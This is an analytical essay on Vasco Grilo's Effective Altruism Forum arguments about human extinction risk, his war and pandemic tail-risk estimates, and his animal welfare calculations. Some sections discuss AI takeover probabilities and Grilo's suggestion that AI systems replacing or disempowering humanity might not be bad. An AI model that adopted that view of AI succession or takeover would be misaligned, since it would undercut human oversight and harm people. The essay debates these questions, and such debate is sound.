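# Vasco Grilo on AI extinction risk and animal welfare

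## Why Grilo stopped putting extinction first

Vasco Grilo is a quantitative researcher who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Giving What We Can's *Vasco Grilo*, a short profile from an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, mentions a background in engineering and volunteer work as a charity analyst. In many posts, Grilo calculates cost-effectiveness, the good done per additional dollar.

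The moral view behind them is expected total hedonistic utilitarianism, on which people should maximise the expected sum of pleasure minus pain over all sentient beings, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Species and date of birth make no difference in themselves, so the pain of a hen or of a person born in the year 3000 counts as much as equal pain in a person alive today.

Forum writers often treat human extinction and existential risk as the same thing. Human extinction means that no humans remain alive, while existential risk is the risk of permanently losing most of the value the future could have. A comment on the philosopher Toby Ord's post *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* points out that an existential catastrophe does not require extinction, and that extinction may not be an existential catastrophe. A permanent worldwide tyranny, for example, would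 be an existential catastrophe with billions of survivors. The philosopher Hilary Greaves has surveyed the competing definitions, and Grilo (2024) shared her survey on the forum in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Grilo's own risk figures are for extinction.

Grilo (2024) reports in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* that, by June 2024, 78% of his donations had gone to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which mainly supports AI safety work. He adds that he had grown sceptical of existential risk work and now thought the best opportunities were in animal welfare. He put the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years at 10^-7, or about one in a million for the decade. Days later he estimated the risk at 10^-7 for the whole decade, nearly all of it from advanced AI.

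### The argument he once accepted

The case for putting extinction first rests on multiplying a small number by an enormous one. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) sets out this case with his own figures, then argues against it.

Grilo took 2.17 × 10^-13 as the reduction in extinction risk per dollar spent. This was the median of the thresholds he had collected from various people for deciding whether a project to reduce existential risk is worth funding. He assumed their thresholds for extinction risk would be similar.

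Grilo estimated the expected value of the future at 1.40 × 10^52 human lives. He took a lower bound of 10^23 lives, meant for an extremely conservative reader, and an upper bound of 10^54, for a civilisation that spends all the resources it can ever reach on running digital people. He used a loguniform distribution, which gives every tenfold range between the bounds the same probability. Half of the probability lies below about 3 × 10^38 lives, but the roughly 6% above 10^52 accounts for 99% of the mean.

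The product is 3.04 × 10^39 lives per dollar. GiveWell's recommended global health charities are the usual benchmark for good done per dollar. GiveWell put the cost of saving one life with bed nets at about $5,000 in 2022, a figure that Grilo (2026) repeats in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* On these numbers, no charity that helps people or animals alive today could do as much good per dollar.

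Grilo's estimate of extinction risk, one in a million, is not low enough to defeat the argument at its first factor. Suppose the risk over the next decade is 10^-7 and removing all of it would cost a trillion dollars. The expected gain is 1.40 × 10^45 lives, or 1.40 × 10^33 per dollar. When the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt listed a tiny risk as one possible way out, Grilo conceded that 10^-7 is "nowhere near as small as needed". He also cannot give people less weight for living later or dismiss small probabilities of huge payoffs, since by his own account he cares only about the expected increase in welfare.

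If the risk of extinction is only 10^-7, the first factor looks too high. At a reduction of 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar, about $460,000 would eliminate the risk, which is not credible. People who set such thresholds presumably think the risk is much greater. But even if the factor were a million or a trillion times smaller, the product would still be astronomical, so Grilo needed an argument against the multiplication itself.

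### Where the saved probability goes

His argument starts from the definition of expected value. Each possible future has a value, measured in lives, and expected value is the sum of those values weighted by their probabilities. An intervention against extinction makes futures with almost no value less likely. Probabilities must still add up to one, so other futures must become more likely, and the gain in expected value depends on which ones.

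The usual calculation spreads the probability removed from extinction over all the futures in which humanity survives, in proportion to how likely they already were. A cut of one percentage point in extinction risk then raises the expected value of the future by about one per cent, and most of the gain comes from the most valuable futures. Grilo thinks this moves the probability to the wrong futures. An intervention obviously makes nearly worthless futures less likely, but a priori he expects the probability to move to futures only slightly better. If the aim is to avoid extinction by 2050, the nearest alternative is a world where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He grants that nobody means this by preventing extinction, but he sees a long series of intermediate outcomes between that world and a universe full of happy digital minds.

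To show how fast the gain could vanish, he supposes that the change in the curve shrinks exponentially as the value v rises. The contribution of futures worth v to the total gain is then proportional to v × e^-v. At v = 1.40 × 10^52, that product is about 10^(-6 × 10^51).

Grilo's evidence for a rapid decline comes from interventions whose effects people can measure. Global health programmes improve the world for some years or decades, then their effect fades towards nothing. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this pattern rapid diminution. Grilo also offers the analogy of a pen that disappears from a desk during a ten-minute absence. It could in principle be as far away as light travels in ten minutes, but it is almost certainly still in the house. He also compares one more year for humanity, out of an expected 1.40 × 10^52 lives, to 1.80 × 10^-35 seconds of a single life. Getting someone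 safely through so short an interval is almost no evidence of how long that person will live.

The formula is weaker than its result suggests, because the result depends on the unit used for v. An exponent has to be a pure number, so counting v in single lives assumes that the effect fades on a scale of one life. If v instead counts blocks of 10^52 lives, the same expression at the same point gives 1.4 × e^-1.4, or about 0.35, which is not negligible.

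A more general version, which is not in Grilo's post, gives the decay a scale s. If an intervention removes a probability Δ from extinction and spreads it over better futures with density (Δ/s) × e^(-v/s), the expected gain is Δ × s. With Grilo's 2.17 × 10^-13 per dollar, the choice of s settles everything:

| Scale s (lives) | What it corresponds to | Lives gained per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
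| 1 | Averting extinction is worth one life | 2.17 × 10^-13 | $4.6 trillion |
| 8 × 10^9 | Roughly, everyone now alive is saved | 1.7 × 10^-3 | $580 |
| 2.4 × 10^10 | Humanity lasts another 300 years | 5.2 × 10^-3 | $190 |
| 1.40 × 10^52 | The whole expected future | 3.04 × 10^39 | Practically zero |

The first row cannot be right, since averting extinction saves at least the people who would have died in it. The second row is a more sensible reading of Grilo's view, and it still makes extinction work almost nine times as cost-effective as bed nets. Extinction work falls behind only when his low risk estimate is included. If the funding threshold reflects a risk of one in ten, the true risk is 10^-7, and a dollar removes the same fraction of the risk in either case, the cost per life rises a millionfold, to about $580 million. Grilo's case therefore depends on both a low risk and a small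 s, because his risk estimates decide the question when s is near the size of the present population but hardly matter when it is astronomical.

### The replies in the comment thread

Cotton-Barratt's first objection was a thought experiment in which the world gains a new risk that has a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise has no effect. This risk lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it would restore the same amount, which is astronomical if the future's expected value is astronomical. Anyone who resists the argument has to hold that near-term risk is astronomically small, that real risks differ from this one in some important way, or that the future does not have astronomical expected value.

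Grilo accepted the arithmetic and "sort of" took the second option. He replied that eliminating a risk gets harder as the time available shrinks and as the stakes grow, so removing an instantaneous threat to the universe would be practically impossible. In his post, he had treated the cost of a given cut in risk as fixed and the benefit as small, whereas here he accepts that the benefit is astronomical and argues that the cost rises to match it. This new argument needs evidence about costs, and Grilo gives none beyond the general observation that any task gets harder with less time to do it.

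Cotton-Barratt then asked why the same reasoning would not show that medical care during birth has a negligible effect on life expectancy. Birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet intervening in it can add decades. Grilo answered that the size of the fraction matters, since a year of human survival directly affects only about 10^-43 of the future's expected value, compared with 10^-6 for a birth. But this difference in degree does not explain why the inference should fail at one ratio and hold at the other. Birth matters because dangers cluster there and most people who get through it live for a long time. Finding out whether humanity's dangers cluster in the same way requires evidence about those dangers, beyond the ratio.

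The commenter Larks made a similar point, noting that a bullet takes about a thousandth of a second to pass through a body, yet shielding someone for that long could give them fifty more years of life. Grilo replied that a person with a bullet 25 cm from their head has a life expectancy of a thousandth of a second, and that if humanity is in that position, its expected future is not astronomical. This reply works only if the bullet is certain to hit. If the chance of being hit is one in ten, the person's life expectancy is still about 45 years, and the shield adds five.

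Toby Crisford objected most forcefully, in September 2024. If p is the chance of extinction in the next year and U is the expected value of the future if humanity survives the year, then the expected value beyond the year is (1 − p) × U. Lowering p by a small amount dp adds U × dp, which is astronomical whenever U is. Grilo answered with a model of 101 possible futures, numbered 0 to 100, where future i has value 10^i − 1. Future 0 is extinction in 2025. If an intervention moves all of its probability to future 1, expected value rises by at most 9, however likely future 100 is.

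The chance of reaching the distant future is the chance of surviving this year, times the chance of surviving the next given survival so far, and so on. Raising the first factor raises the product unless later factors fall enough to cancel the gain. Crisford asked whether Grilo was claiming that preventing extinction in 2025 makes extinction in later years more likely, even among worlds that survive 2025. "Yes, I think so," Grilo replied. He did not expect people to get worse at managing risks, but he thought it far easier to move probability to a nearby future than to a distant one, just as it is easier to move a weight a short distance than a long one.

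This argument has some merit. A world that narrowly escapes extinction is probably more dangerous than the average world, and Cotton-Barratt himself accepted that a good part of the saved probability goes to worlds that die out a little later. But to reduce the gain from 1.40 × 10^52 lives to roughly the present population, rescued worlds would have to be some 10^42 times less likely than other surviving worlds to reach the best futures. They might well be ten or a thousand times less likely, but nothing in the thread supports a factor of 10^42, and the analogy with moving weights doesn't provide a number.

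Crisford did agree with the title of Grilo's post, but for a different reason. A species can expect an astronomically long future only if its risk of extinction is minute in nearly every century. There is then little risk to remove in this century either, unless we live in a "time of perils", in which the danger is high now but will fall close to zero if we survive. On this view, U itself is in doubt. Grilo did not adopt this view, and ended the exchange by saying he still guessed that the future is astronomically valuable and that no intervention is astronomically cost-effective. Of the positions discussed, that combination is the hardest to defend, and Crisford's alternative would have led him to nearly the same practical conclusion.

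Other commenters, including Fin Moorhouse, asked about the shape of the curve. Moorhouse described one with two peaks, one at ruin and one close to the best possible future, and compared it to the prospects of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island whose only way home is a dangerous week on a raft. Anyone who survives the week can expect a normal lifespan, and very few die shortly afterwards. Moorhouse did not insist that humanity is in this situation, and noted that the means of preventing extinction might close off the best futures, or that survival might make very bad futures more likely along with good ones. Grilo said he did not know whether the curve has two peaks, but that even if it does, the best outcomes would become only infinitesimally more likely. But if there are two peaks, hardly any of the probability removed from extinction can shift to middling futures, so Grilo's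 answer requires the intervention to create a new cluster of short-lived worlds that nobody had reason to expect.

Dan Keys imagined many civilisations at about humanity's level of technology. Some end up with astronomical value, and some of those come close to extinction on the way. So some of the civilisations that die out would have reached astronomical value if they had been luckier once, and humanity today might be one of this kind. Unless such cases are vanishingly rare, averting a random extinction is worth an astronomical amount. Grilo replied that they are vanishingly rare. If he means that civilisations of astronomical value are rare, he has to give up his own estimate of the future's value. To keep that estimate, he has to claim that civilisations that died out differ profoundly from those that barely survived, but chance alone would separate many of them.

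All these exchanges involve a disagreement about priors, the probabilities one assigns before looking at the evidence in a particular case. Cotton-Barratt thought it reasonable to start out sceptical of claims about very large stakes, but accused Grilo of "dogmatically sticking with the prior" despite a plain reason to revise it, namely that early extinction would forfeit any realistic chance of spreading to the stars. Grilo asked whether anyone could name an intervention whose estimated effect on welfare does not fade to nothing within a few centuries. Cotton-Barratt suggested saving a species from extinction. Grilo did not see how that would permanently raise welfare, and he wanted empirical evidence instead of hypothetical examples.

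Cotton-Barratt thought that people measure long-run effects so badly that the absence of proven cases means little, and that one should reason from mechanisms instead. Grilo agreed that he was doing the opposite, taking the effects that can be measured and assuming the rest are similar until data show otherwise. Grilo's question is a strong challenge to confident claims about the far future, but a much weaker one to claims about extinction. The measured cases are health programmes, and nobody expects a bed net to change whether there are people in a thousand years, as extinction plainly does. In an exchange collected in *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, the philosopher Richard Y Chappell similarly replied that pointing to other possible outcomes does nothing to undermine a non-negligible chance that averting extinction extends civilisation for a very long time. Grilo found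 that chance far from obvious and said he knew of no reasonably quantitative and empirical model of it.

### AI successors

Grilo also cares less about human extinction because he thinks extinction caused by AI might not be a catastrophe. This reason does not depend on how probabilities change. In *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, Grilo (2023) asked why people nearly always assume that it would be. He wondered whether, if humans matter more than other species for the future because they are better able to shape it, more intelligent agents might do better still, at least if there are moral truths to discover.

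By June 2024, Grilo had moved from asking this question to guessing at an answer. If advanced AI ends biological humanity, he wrote, humans will very likely have suitable successors, either AI systems or some combination of AI and humans. He was similarly relaxed about natural disasters, estimating a 0.0513% chance that a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago would not be followed by a full recovery. On a view that counts only pleasure and pain, the successors' biology is irrelevant as long as they have experiences and those experiences are good.

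Ariel Simnegar objected that this seems to deny the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any intelligence can have almost any goals. If the thesis is true, a very capable AI could be indifferent to welfare, including its own. Simnegar added that if another species had to evolve to replace humanity, the delay of millions of years would put an enormous share of the universe permanently out of reach. Grilo answered that he had no strong views on whether futures run by humans, AI or another species would be equally good, and that this was not his main claim.

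He was right to keep the two separate, since the successor view is not enough to support the conclusion by itself. Even if successors would realise 99% of the value humans would have, the missing 1% of 1.40 × 10^52 lives would still be an astronomical loss. Moorhouse thought literal extinction much less likely than AI going badly in other ways. On the successor view, someone with Grilo's ethics would instead fear a future full of suffering minds, or one with no minds at all, whether or not any humans were still around.

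### Later restatements

Grilo made the argument again on 23 May 2025, in the discussion under *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had argued there that very large future populations are not vanishingly unlikely, partly because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no clear group wants to stop them. Grilo granted that annual risk might become very low and populations very large. He then wrote the value of the future as p × V, where p is the probability of reaching lasting safety and V is the expected value once there. He argued that cutting near-term extinction risk would barely change p, repeating that the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. He knew of no model connecting near-term risk to p, only pure guesses. He also suggested that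 raising V by 1%, perhaps through work on the welfare of wild invertebrates, might be cheaper than raising p by 1%.

In the same discussion, the economist Philip Trammell pointed out that Thorstad accepts that long-term benefits dominated for the Spaceguard Survey, a programme to find dangerous asteroids. This is a difficulty for anyone who borrows the idea of rapid diminution from Thorstad, though he regards the survey as special because astronomers can predict orbits with great precision. The survey is still a possible answer to Grilo's question about effects that do not fade, but no one has measured it.

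In 2026 Grilo turned to a more modest claim, in line with the suggestion about V. His forum profile lists a July post whose title states that accelerating the growth of value is as valuable, per percentage point, as decreasing "value extinction risk", whatever the future looks like. This is because each change raises the expected value of the future by roughly the same percentage, the proportional reasoning Crisford had defended. The claim need not contradict the 2024 post, since value can outlast humans, but it doesn't rely on decay.

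In August 2026 Grilo summarised, with the help of an AI model, a chapter in which Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept the astronomical stakes and question only whether extinction work is uniquely good at addressing them. Their central case is a war that kills half of all people and destroys half of all capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before and earns the same wage, so in standard economic models families have as many children as they otherwise would, and the population is permanently half what it would have been. Preventing the loss of a given proportion of people and capital is then as valuable as an equal proportional cut in extinction risk. Alexandrie and Eden construct a package of bed nets and capital transfers, at about $45,000 per life saved, that yields 2.75 × 10^11 future lives per $100, against an earlier estimate of 2 × 10^8 for work on biological threats. They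 warn against taking the figure literally. It depends on a donation's effect on population lasting for the whole of the future, and in 2024 Grilo had challenged anyone to show such a lasting effect for any intervention.

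## How Grilo estimates the chance of extinction

Grilo's estimates of the chance that humanity soon goes extinct differ by a factor of ten. The higher one, 10^-7 a year or about 10^-6 for the decade, comes from *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He repeated it to Linch, a forum writer who had remarked that Grilo's probabilities were closer to the lifetime risk of dying from lightning than from heart disease. Grilo agreed and calculated that ten years of exposure to lightning carry about the same risk, since lightning strikes roughly one person in a million each year and nearly 90% of victims survive. He gave the lower figure, 10^-7 for the whole decade, in a mid-2025 comment on *ai might kill everyone*, a blog post whose author put the chance of AI doing so at 1% or 2%.

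Both figures cover extinction from any cause. Grilo's estimates for most causes other than AI are far lower, and he extrapolated several of them from historical death tolls.

### War deaths since 1816

In his first study of this kind, published on 2 December 2023, Grilo found that the chance of a terrorist attack causing extinction was astronomically low. The same month, he studied the risk from war in response to the researcher Stephen Clare, who had estimated the chance of a war wiping out humanity this century at about 1%.

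Clare had relied on a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to the deaths in past wars. Under a power law, the probability that deaths exceed x is (m/x)^α, where m and α are constants estimated from the data. Each tenfold increase in the death toll therefore cuts the probability by the same factor. A war that has killed 800 million people is as likely to reach 8 billion as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion. A war can't kill 80 billion people with today's population, so Grilo argued that the probability must eventually fall faster than it does under a power law. He is right, but the limit on deaths doesn't establish the death toll at which the faster fall begins.

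Grilo took yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 from the Correlates of War dataset and divided them by the world population. To account for civilians, he assumed that combatants make up half of all war deaths. Extinction would be a year in which total war deaths reach 100% of the population. In the worst year in the data, they reached about 0.3%.

Grilo kept only the worst 10% of years, about 20 of them, because ordinary years are little help in predicting extreme ones. He then used software to fit 111 types of probability distribution to the logarithms of the death rates in those years. For each distribution, he took the probability of the death rate reaching 100% and multiplied it by 10%, the chance that a year is among the worst 10%. He ranked the distributions by how closely they matched the data and took the median of the estimates from the best ones.

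| Estimate | Annual probability that war causes extinction |
|---|---|
| Median of the 10 best curves | 0 |
| Mean of the 10 best curves | 1.09 × 10^-14 |
| Median of the 100 best curves (Grilo's choice) | 6.36 × 10^-14 |
| Mean of the 100 best curves | 0.132% |
| Power law alone | 0.0122% |
| Clare's estimate, as a yearly rate | 0.0124% |

Grilo's power law gives almost exactly Clare's result, although Clare's source counted deaths per war and Grilo counted deaths per year. The enormous gap between their conclusions therefore comes from the choice of curves and how they are combined.

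Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for 20 years, commented on a draft. He warned that a close match by Grilo's measure does not show that a curve suits data with rare, huge events. He said a proper analysis would first test which curves are statistically plausible, then combine only the plausible ones. In his professional opinion, the calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo kept his method but agreed that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

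Also, 12 of the 20 years fall in the two world wars, so the curves are fitted largely to two events.

### Median or mean

Suppose five curves match the data about equally well and give annual risks of 0, 10^-15, 10^-13, 10^-9 and 1%. The median is the middle value, 10^-13. The mean is 0.2%, which is 20 billion times the median, and almost all of it comes from the last curve. If that curve gave 10% instead of 1%, the mean would rise tenfold but the median would stay the same.

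Grilo's curves show the same pattern. The mean of the best 33 is extremely low, but the 34th gives 0.0219%, which alone raises the mean to 6.45 × 10^-6. Grilo thought it absurd that one curve out of 34 should raise the estimate by eight orders of magnitude.

Ryan Greenblatt thought the mean, or something close to it, was right here. If ten models of the tail each start with a 10% chance of being correct, and the data barely distinguish between them, the probability of extinction is the average of their estimates. Outliers should dominate that average, because the risk comes from the possibility that one of the alarming models is true. Another commenter concluded that the priority is to rule out a fat tail, in which extreme events stay fairly likely.

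Grilo accepted that the models are mutually exclusive and that Greenblatt had a point in theory. In practice, he preferred a method that does not let extremely high predictions outweigh extremely low ones. He noted that the median had outperformed the mean on the forecasting site Metaculus, and that Samotsvety, a leading forecasting group, discards its highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. He also quoted an example in which an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and a well-informed insider gives it one in 1,000. If the insider instead says one in 10,000, the mean stays at about 5%, so the insider's knowledge has almost no effect on it.

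These are good reasons for using something like a median to combine the judgements of people, who may know different things, but they do not apply well to curves that are all fitted to the same 20 years of data. Grilo can reasonably give less weight to curves with implausible implications, but his preferred number requires giving the power law almost no weight. For the power law to add no more than 6.36 × 10^-14 to a weighted average, its weight would have to be below about one in two billion. A weight of 1% would add 1.2 × 10^-6 a year, twelve times Grilo's figure for extinction from all causes.

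Grilo's better argument was that the alarming curves imply far too high a chance that a huge war would kill everyone. For the annual risk to be as high as 0.0122%, a war that kills at least 10% of humanity in a year must have at least a 14.8% chance of causing extinction. Clare found this framing compelling. He did not think 14.8% was ludicrous, but said his own estimate might be about ten times too high.

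This disagreement is more useful, because people can reason about how a war that kills 800 million might go on to kill the rest. But it doesn't lead to Grilo's preferred estimate. One of his fitted curves has a conditional chance of 1.44% and gives an annual risk of 3.41 × 10^-7, which is more than five million times that estimate. He suspected that the true conditional chance was many orders of magnitude lower, but the war data contain no year in which even 1% of humanity died.

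### Whether past wars are a guide

Clare agreed that his original estimate was too high and that he should have allowed for other curves, but he thought Grilo's estimate was too low. He doubted that wars since 1816 can all be treated as draws from the same distribution. The Second World War was so large partly because globalisation and new weapons had made such a war possible, and the range of possible wars has probably shifted again since. The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, along with research on biological weapons and military interest in AI. Clare thought the present risk was higher than 6.36 × 10^-14 a year, which implies roughly one extinction every 15 trillion years.

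Grilo replied that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend since 1400, even though weapons improved throughout. He said that protection improves too, and that deterrence may make more destructive weapons less likely to be used. He added that the area nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike had fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962. He thought people cannot intuitively tell a risk of 10^-14 from one of 0.01%, since both are negligible compared with an ordinary person's yearly chance of dying.

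The lack of a trend is evidence about typical wars, and it counts against assuming that better weapons mean more deaths. It is much weaker evidence about how deadly a nuclear war would be, because no war in the data involved nuclear attacks by both sides.

Grilo also told Clare that the war figure was a prior, not his best guess about the future. He acknowledged that knowledge of modern weapons, or of how a war might lead to a wider collapse, could justify a much higher estimate. But he thought it would take extraordinary evidence to raise the estimate enough for extinction to be at all likely.

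Greenblatt tested this idea with asteroids. Applying Grilo's method to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years would give an absurdly small chance of an impact killing a billion people. Astronomers use other evidence and estimate a much higher chance. So either other evidence should often override such tiny priors, or the method produces bad priors.

Grilo answered that extrapolation gets less reliable the further it goes beyond the data. The worst war year was about 2.5 orders of magnitude short of extinction, while the worst asteroid year was at least seven orders short. He also cited Salotti's published estimate of 2.2 × 10^-14 a year for extinction from asteroids and comets, which suggests that a very low figure from his method would have been right. The first reply shows that wars suit the method better than asteroids do, but the second does not address the test, which concerned a billion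 deaths rather than extinction.

### Six centuries of conflict

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Grilo extended the analysis to the 601 years from 1400 to 2000, using a new source, Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which includes civilian deaths and smaller conflicts. Its early records are very incomplete, so Grilo scaled up the recorded deaths, assuming that the catalog captures 4% of the true total in 1400, 10% in 1700, 22.5% in 1800 and 90% in 1900. These shares came from Brecke, who called them little better than a wild guess. The correction moves the worst years from the world wars to the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War.

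The fitted curves disagreed even more than before. Their median annual risk was 0, their mean was 0.592%, and the highest 5% of estimates were about 5% or more. Grilo pointed out that at an annual risk of 5%, humanity would have had practically no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000. This is also a fair objection to the simple mean, since an annual risk of 0.592% would leave only about a 3% chance of surviving those 601 years. It is a much weaker objection to the earlier study's mean of 0.132%, which gives a 77% chance of surviving the 199 years of that study's data.

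Grilo therefore put more weight on a different method. He fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years to see how the results changed further into the tail.

| Years used for the power law | Annual probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Worst 287 | About 0.012% |
| Worst 132 | About 0.001% |
| Worst 32 | 8.98 × 10^-12 |

The first row is again consistent with Clare's estimate. In the rows below it, the risk declines gradually until the fit includes only years in which conflicts killed more than about 0.1% of humanity, and then it drops sharply. Grilo thought the most extreme years deserved the most weight and that 32 of them "feels like a sufficient sample size to ensure reliability".

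That confidence seems misplaced. The Thirty Years' War spanned 31 calendar years (1618 to 1648), so it alone may account for nearly the whole sample. If it does, the steep drop in the curve mostly reflects how the dataset spreads that war's deaths across those years, and is very weak evidence about how often wars of different sizes occur.

Linch objected more generally that a few hundred data points cannot rule out a wrong model with the confidence Grilo needed. Grilo had compared an extinction-level conflict to a person growing taller than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which past heights show to be practically impossible. Linch replied that we are sure of this for physical reasons. Muscles could not support such a body, there would not be enough food or air, and nobody lives long enough to grow that much. Without those reasons, a curve fitted to past heights would justify far less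 confidence.

Linch gave the example of men's heights, which average about 172 cm with a standard deviation of 8 cm. If heights follow a normal distribution, the tallest of the roughly 70 million boys born in a year should reach about 218 cm, and a height of 242 cm should be over a million times less likely than that. Linch would still have bet, at odds of a million to one, on somebody born in 2024 reaching 242 cm. Another commenter noted that several people born since 1980 already have.

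Grilo turned down the bet. He said his method would have avoided this error because it uses the extreme cases directly, and the 33rd tallest person on record was 2.42 m tall. His reply addresses the example, but not the broader point that very different curves can match the same few extreme observations. Grilo conceded that it was unclear whether the conflict data put the annual risk above or below 10^-9. Linch had tried to model extinction from nuclear war or volcanoes but had not found a model they were happy with.

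### Pandemics and other hazards

In July 2024, Grilo applied the same method to epidemics from 1500 to 2023 and got a very different answer. On his corrected figures, disease killed 10.3% of humanity in 1520 alone, as epidemics spread through the Americas. As he narrowed the fit to the worst years, his estimate of the annual probability of extinction rose and fell, at one point reaching 0.0823%. It became astronomically low only when he used just the two worst years, a sample he accepted was far too small. He concluded that a pandemic could possibly cause human extinction, at least on priors.

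A commenter pointed out that the worst epidemics of the 1500s came from Old World diseases reaching people who had never been exposed to them, which could not happen on that scale today. Grilo agreed, and guessed that the annual chance of extinction from a natural pandemic was below 10^-10. The commenter's point is a good reason to lower the estimate, but Grilo lowered it by more than six orders of magnitude from the highest figure in his own historical analysis without a calculation. Yet he asks for extraordinary evidence before raising the risk of war by a similar amount.

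The same commenter worried more about human-made pandemics, which the historical data cannot include. Grilo answered that technology had advanced since 1500 while the share of people dying in epidemics had fallen. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, directly estimated the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100. The median estimate works out to 1.28 × 10^-6 a year among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 1.29 × 10^-4 a year among experts in the field. The superforecasters' figure for this one cause is about 13 times Grilo's for all causes.

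Grilo's numbers for other hazards are far lower. In a discussion under *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, he gave annual extinction risks of 5.93 × 10^-12 for nuclear winter, 3.38 × 10^-14 for volcanoes and 2.20 × 10^-14 for asteroids and comets. When somebody asked elsewhere how the nuclear figure allowed for the model being wrong, he replied that he had assumed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if the world could not produce enough calories. That assumption is a guess, and the result depends directly on it. Fin Moorhouse cited Grilo's work on conflict and nuclear winter as grounds for doubting that extinction is likely this century, but noted that it leaves open the risks from AI and from pandemics engineered with AI's help.

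### From war to AI

A commenter on the war study asked whether the same approach would prove AI safe. One could count the people killed by machines in factories and traffic, find they are a tiny share of humanity, and conclude that AI is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because deaths in car accidents do not capture what makes advanced AI dangerous. He thought it was better to look at how species have gone extinct, since one common cause is the arrival of another species to which the first has had no chance to adapt, and advanced AI is much more like a new species than a car.

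Grilo said the greatest risk from AI was natural selection favouring AIs over humans, though he did not think this would necessarily be bad. He also told Clare that an annual AI extinction risk as low as 6.36 × 10^-14 would not make sense. His AI estimate is therefore separate from the war data and about a million times higher than his preferred war figure.

In a comment about his bet, Grilo explained how he reached his estimate. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests an extinction risk of 10^-6 a year. He guessed that the true figure was about a tenth of that because humans currently have tight control of AI development. Arguments for a much higher risk did not convince him. In the mid-2025 comment he reduced the figure by more, from 10^-5 to 10^-7 for the decade, because humans are more resilient than other mammals and live all over the globe. He added that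 mammal species usually die out through climate change or competition from other species, which are both much less likely to wipe out humans.

The mammal average is a strange starting point for someone who thinks of AI as a new species, because it covers long periods when most species faced no such competitor, and the question is what happens when one arrives. A commenter in the discussion of the bet suggested a closer parallel, the disappearance of the other hominids after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Grilo replied that it was unclear whether extinction risk had risen in the last hundred years, and pointed to his low estimate for nuclear war. His reply does not address competition from a more capable species, which he had called the main danger.

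He also split the figure into two guesses, a 0.1% chance that gross world product would grow by at least 30% in a single year by the end of 2027, and a 0.01% chance of extinction if it did. Their product is 10^-7, the closest he comes to a figure for AI alone. But he said he had chosen the guesses to be consistent with 10^-7, so they don't independently support it. The second guess matters most because it implies that humanity would have a 99.99% chance of surviving even explosive growth driven by AI.

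Grilo has said he would raise his estimate considerably if an AI catastrophe killed a million people in a year, or if a quantitative model with inputs based on empirical data gave a high risk. Asking for such a model is reasonable, but his own estimate does not come from one either. It is a judgement, shaped by his view that people who work on these risks give too little weight to historical frequencies.

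Most leaders in AI safety disagree with him by a wide margin. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The organisers acknowledged that such a group leans towards people who already take these risks seriously.

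The 25% is not directly comparable to Grilo's one in a million, because it covers about 74 years instead of ten and includes futures in which people survive but lose control. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% while seeing a significant chance of disempowerment. A rough conversion still leaves a large gap. If the risk were spread evenly over time, 25% by 2100 would be nearly 4% per decade. If only a tenth of that were extinction, the chance of extinction per decade would be about 4,000 times Grilo's estimate.

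In the comments, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at 35%. He mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction within the following 300 years. Together, these estimates imply about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the coming decade and humanity goes extinct as a result.

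Grilo objected that the survey understated how much informed people disagree. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of answers from experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 9.45 × 10^-7 to 37%. If Grilo's estimate of 10^-7 a year held for the 78 years of that forecast, the total risk would be about 8 × 10^-6, near the bottom of that range.

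## Grilo's animal welfare calculations

A tiny risk of extinction makes AI safety work look less valuable, but showing that helping animals is better also requires an estimate of how much good a dollar does for animals. For years, Grilo's main example was corporate campaigns, in which charities press companies to adopt better standards for farmed animals. Cage-free campaigns aim to get laying hens out of cages, and broiler campaigns push for slower-growing breeds of chickens raised for meat.

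In *Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare are 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's* (July 2022), Grilo estimated the benefit of a dollar spent on these campaigns by multiplying the years of chicken life it improves, the welfare gained in each year, and the moral weight of a chicken relative to a human. All three factors were uncertain, so he ran a simulation with 10 million random draws. In the simulation, a dollar produced an average of 151 years of healthy human life or the equivalent, about 11,600 times as much as a dollar given to GiveWell's main fund.

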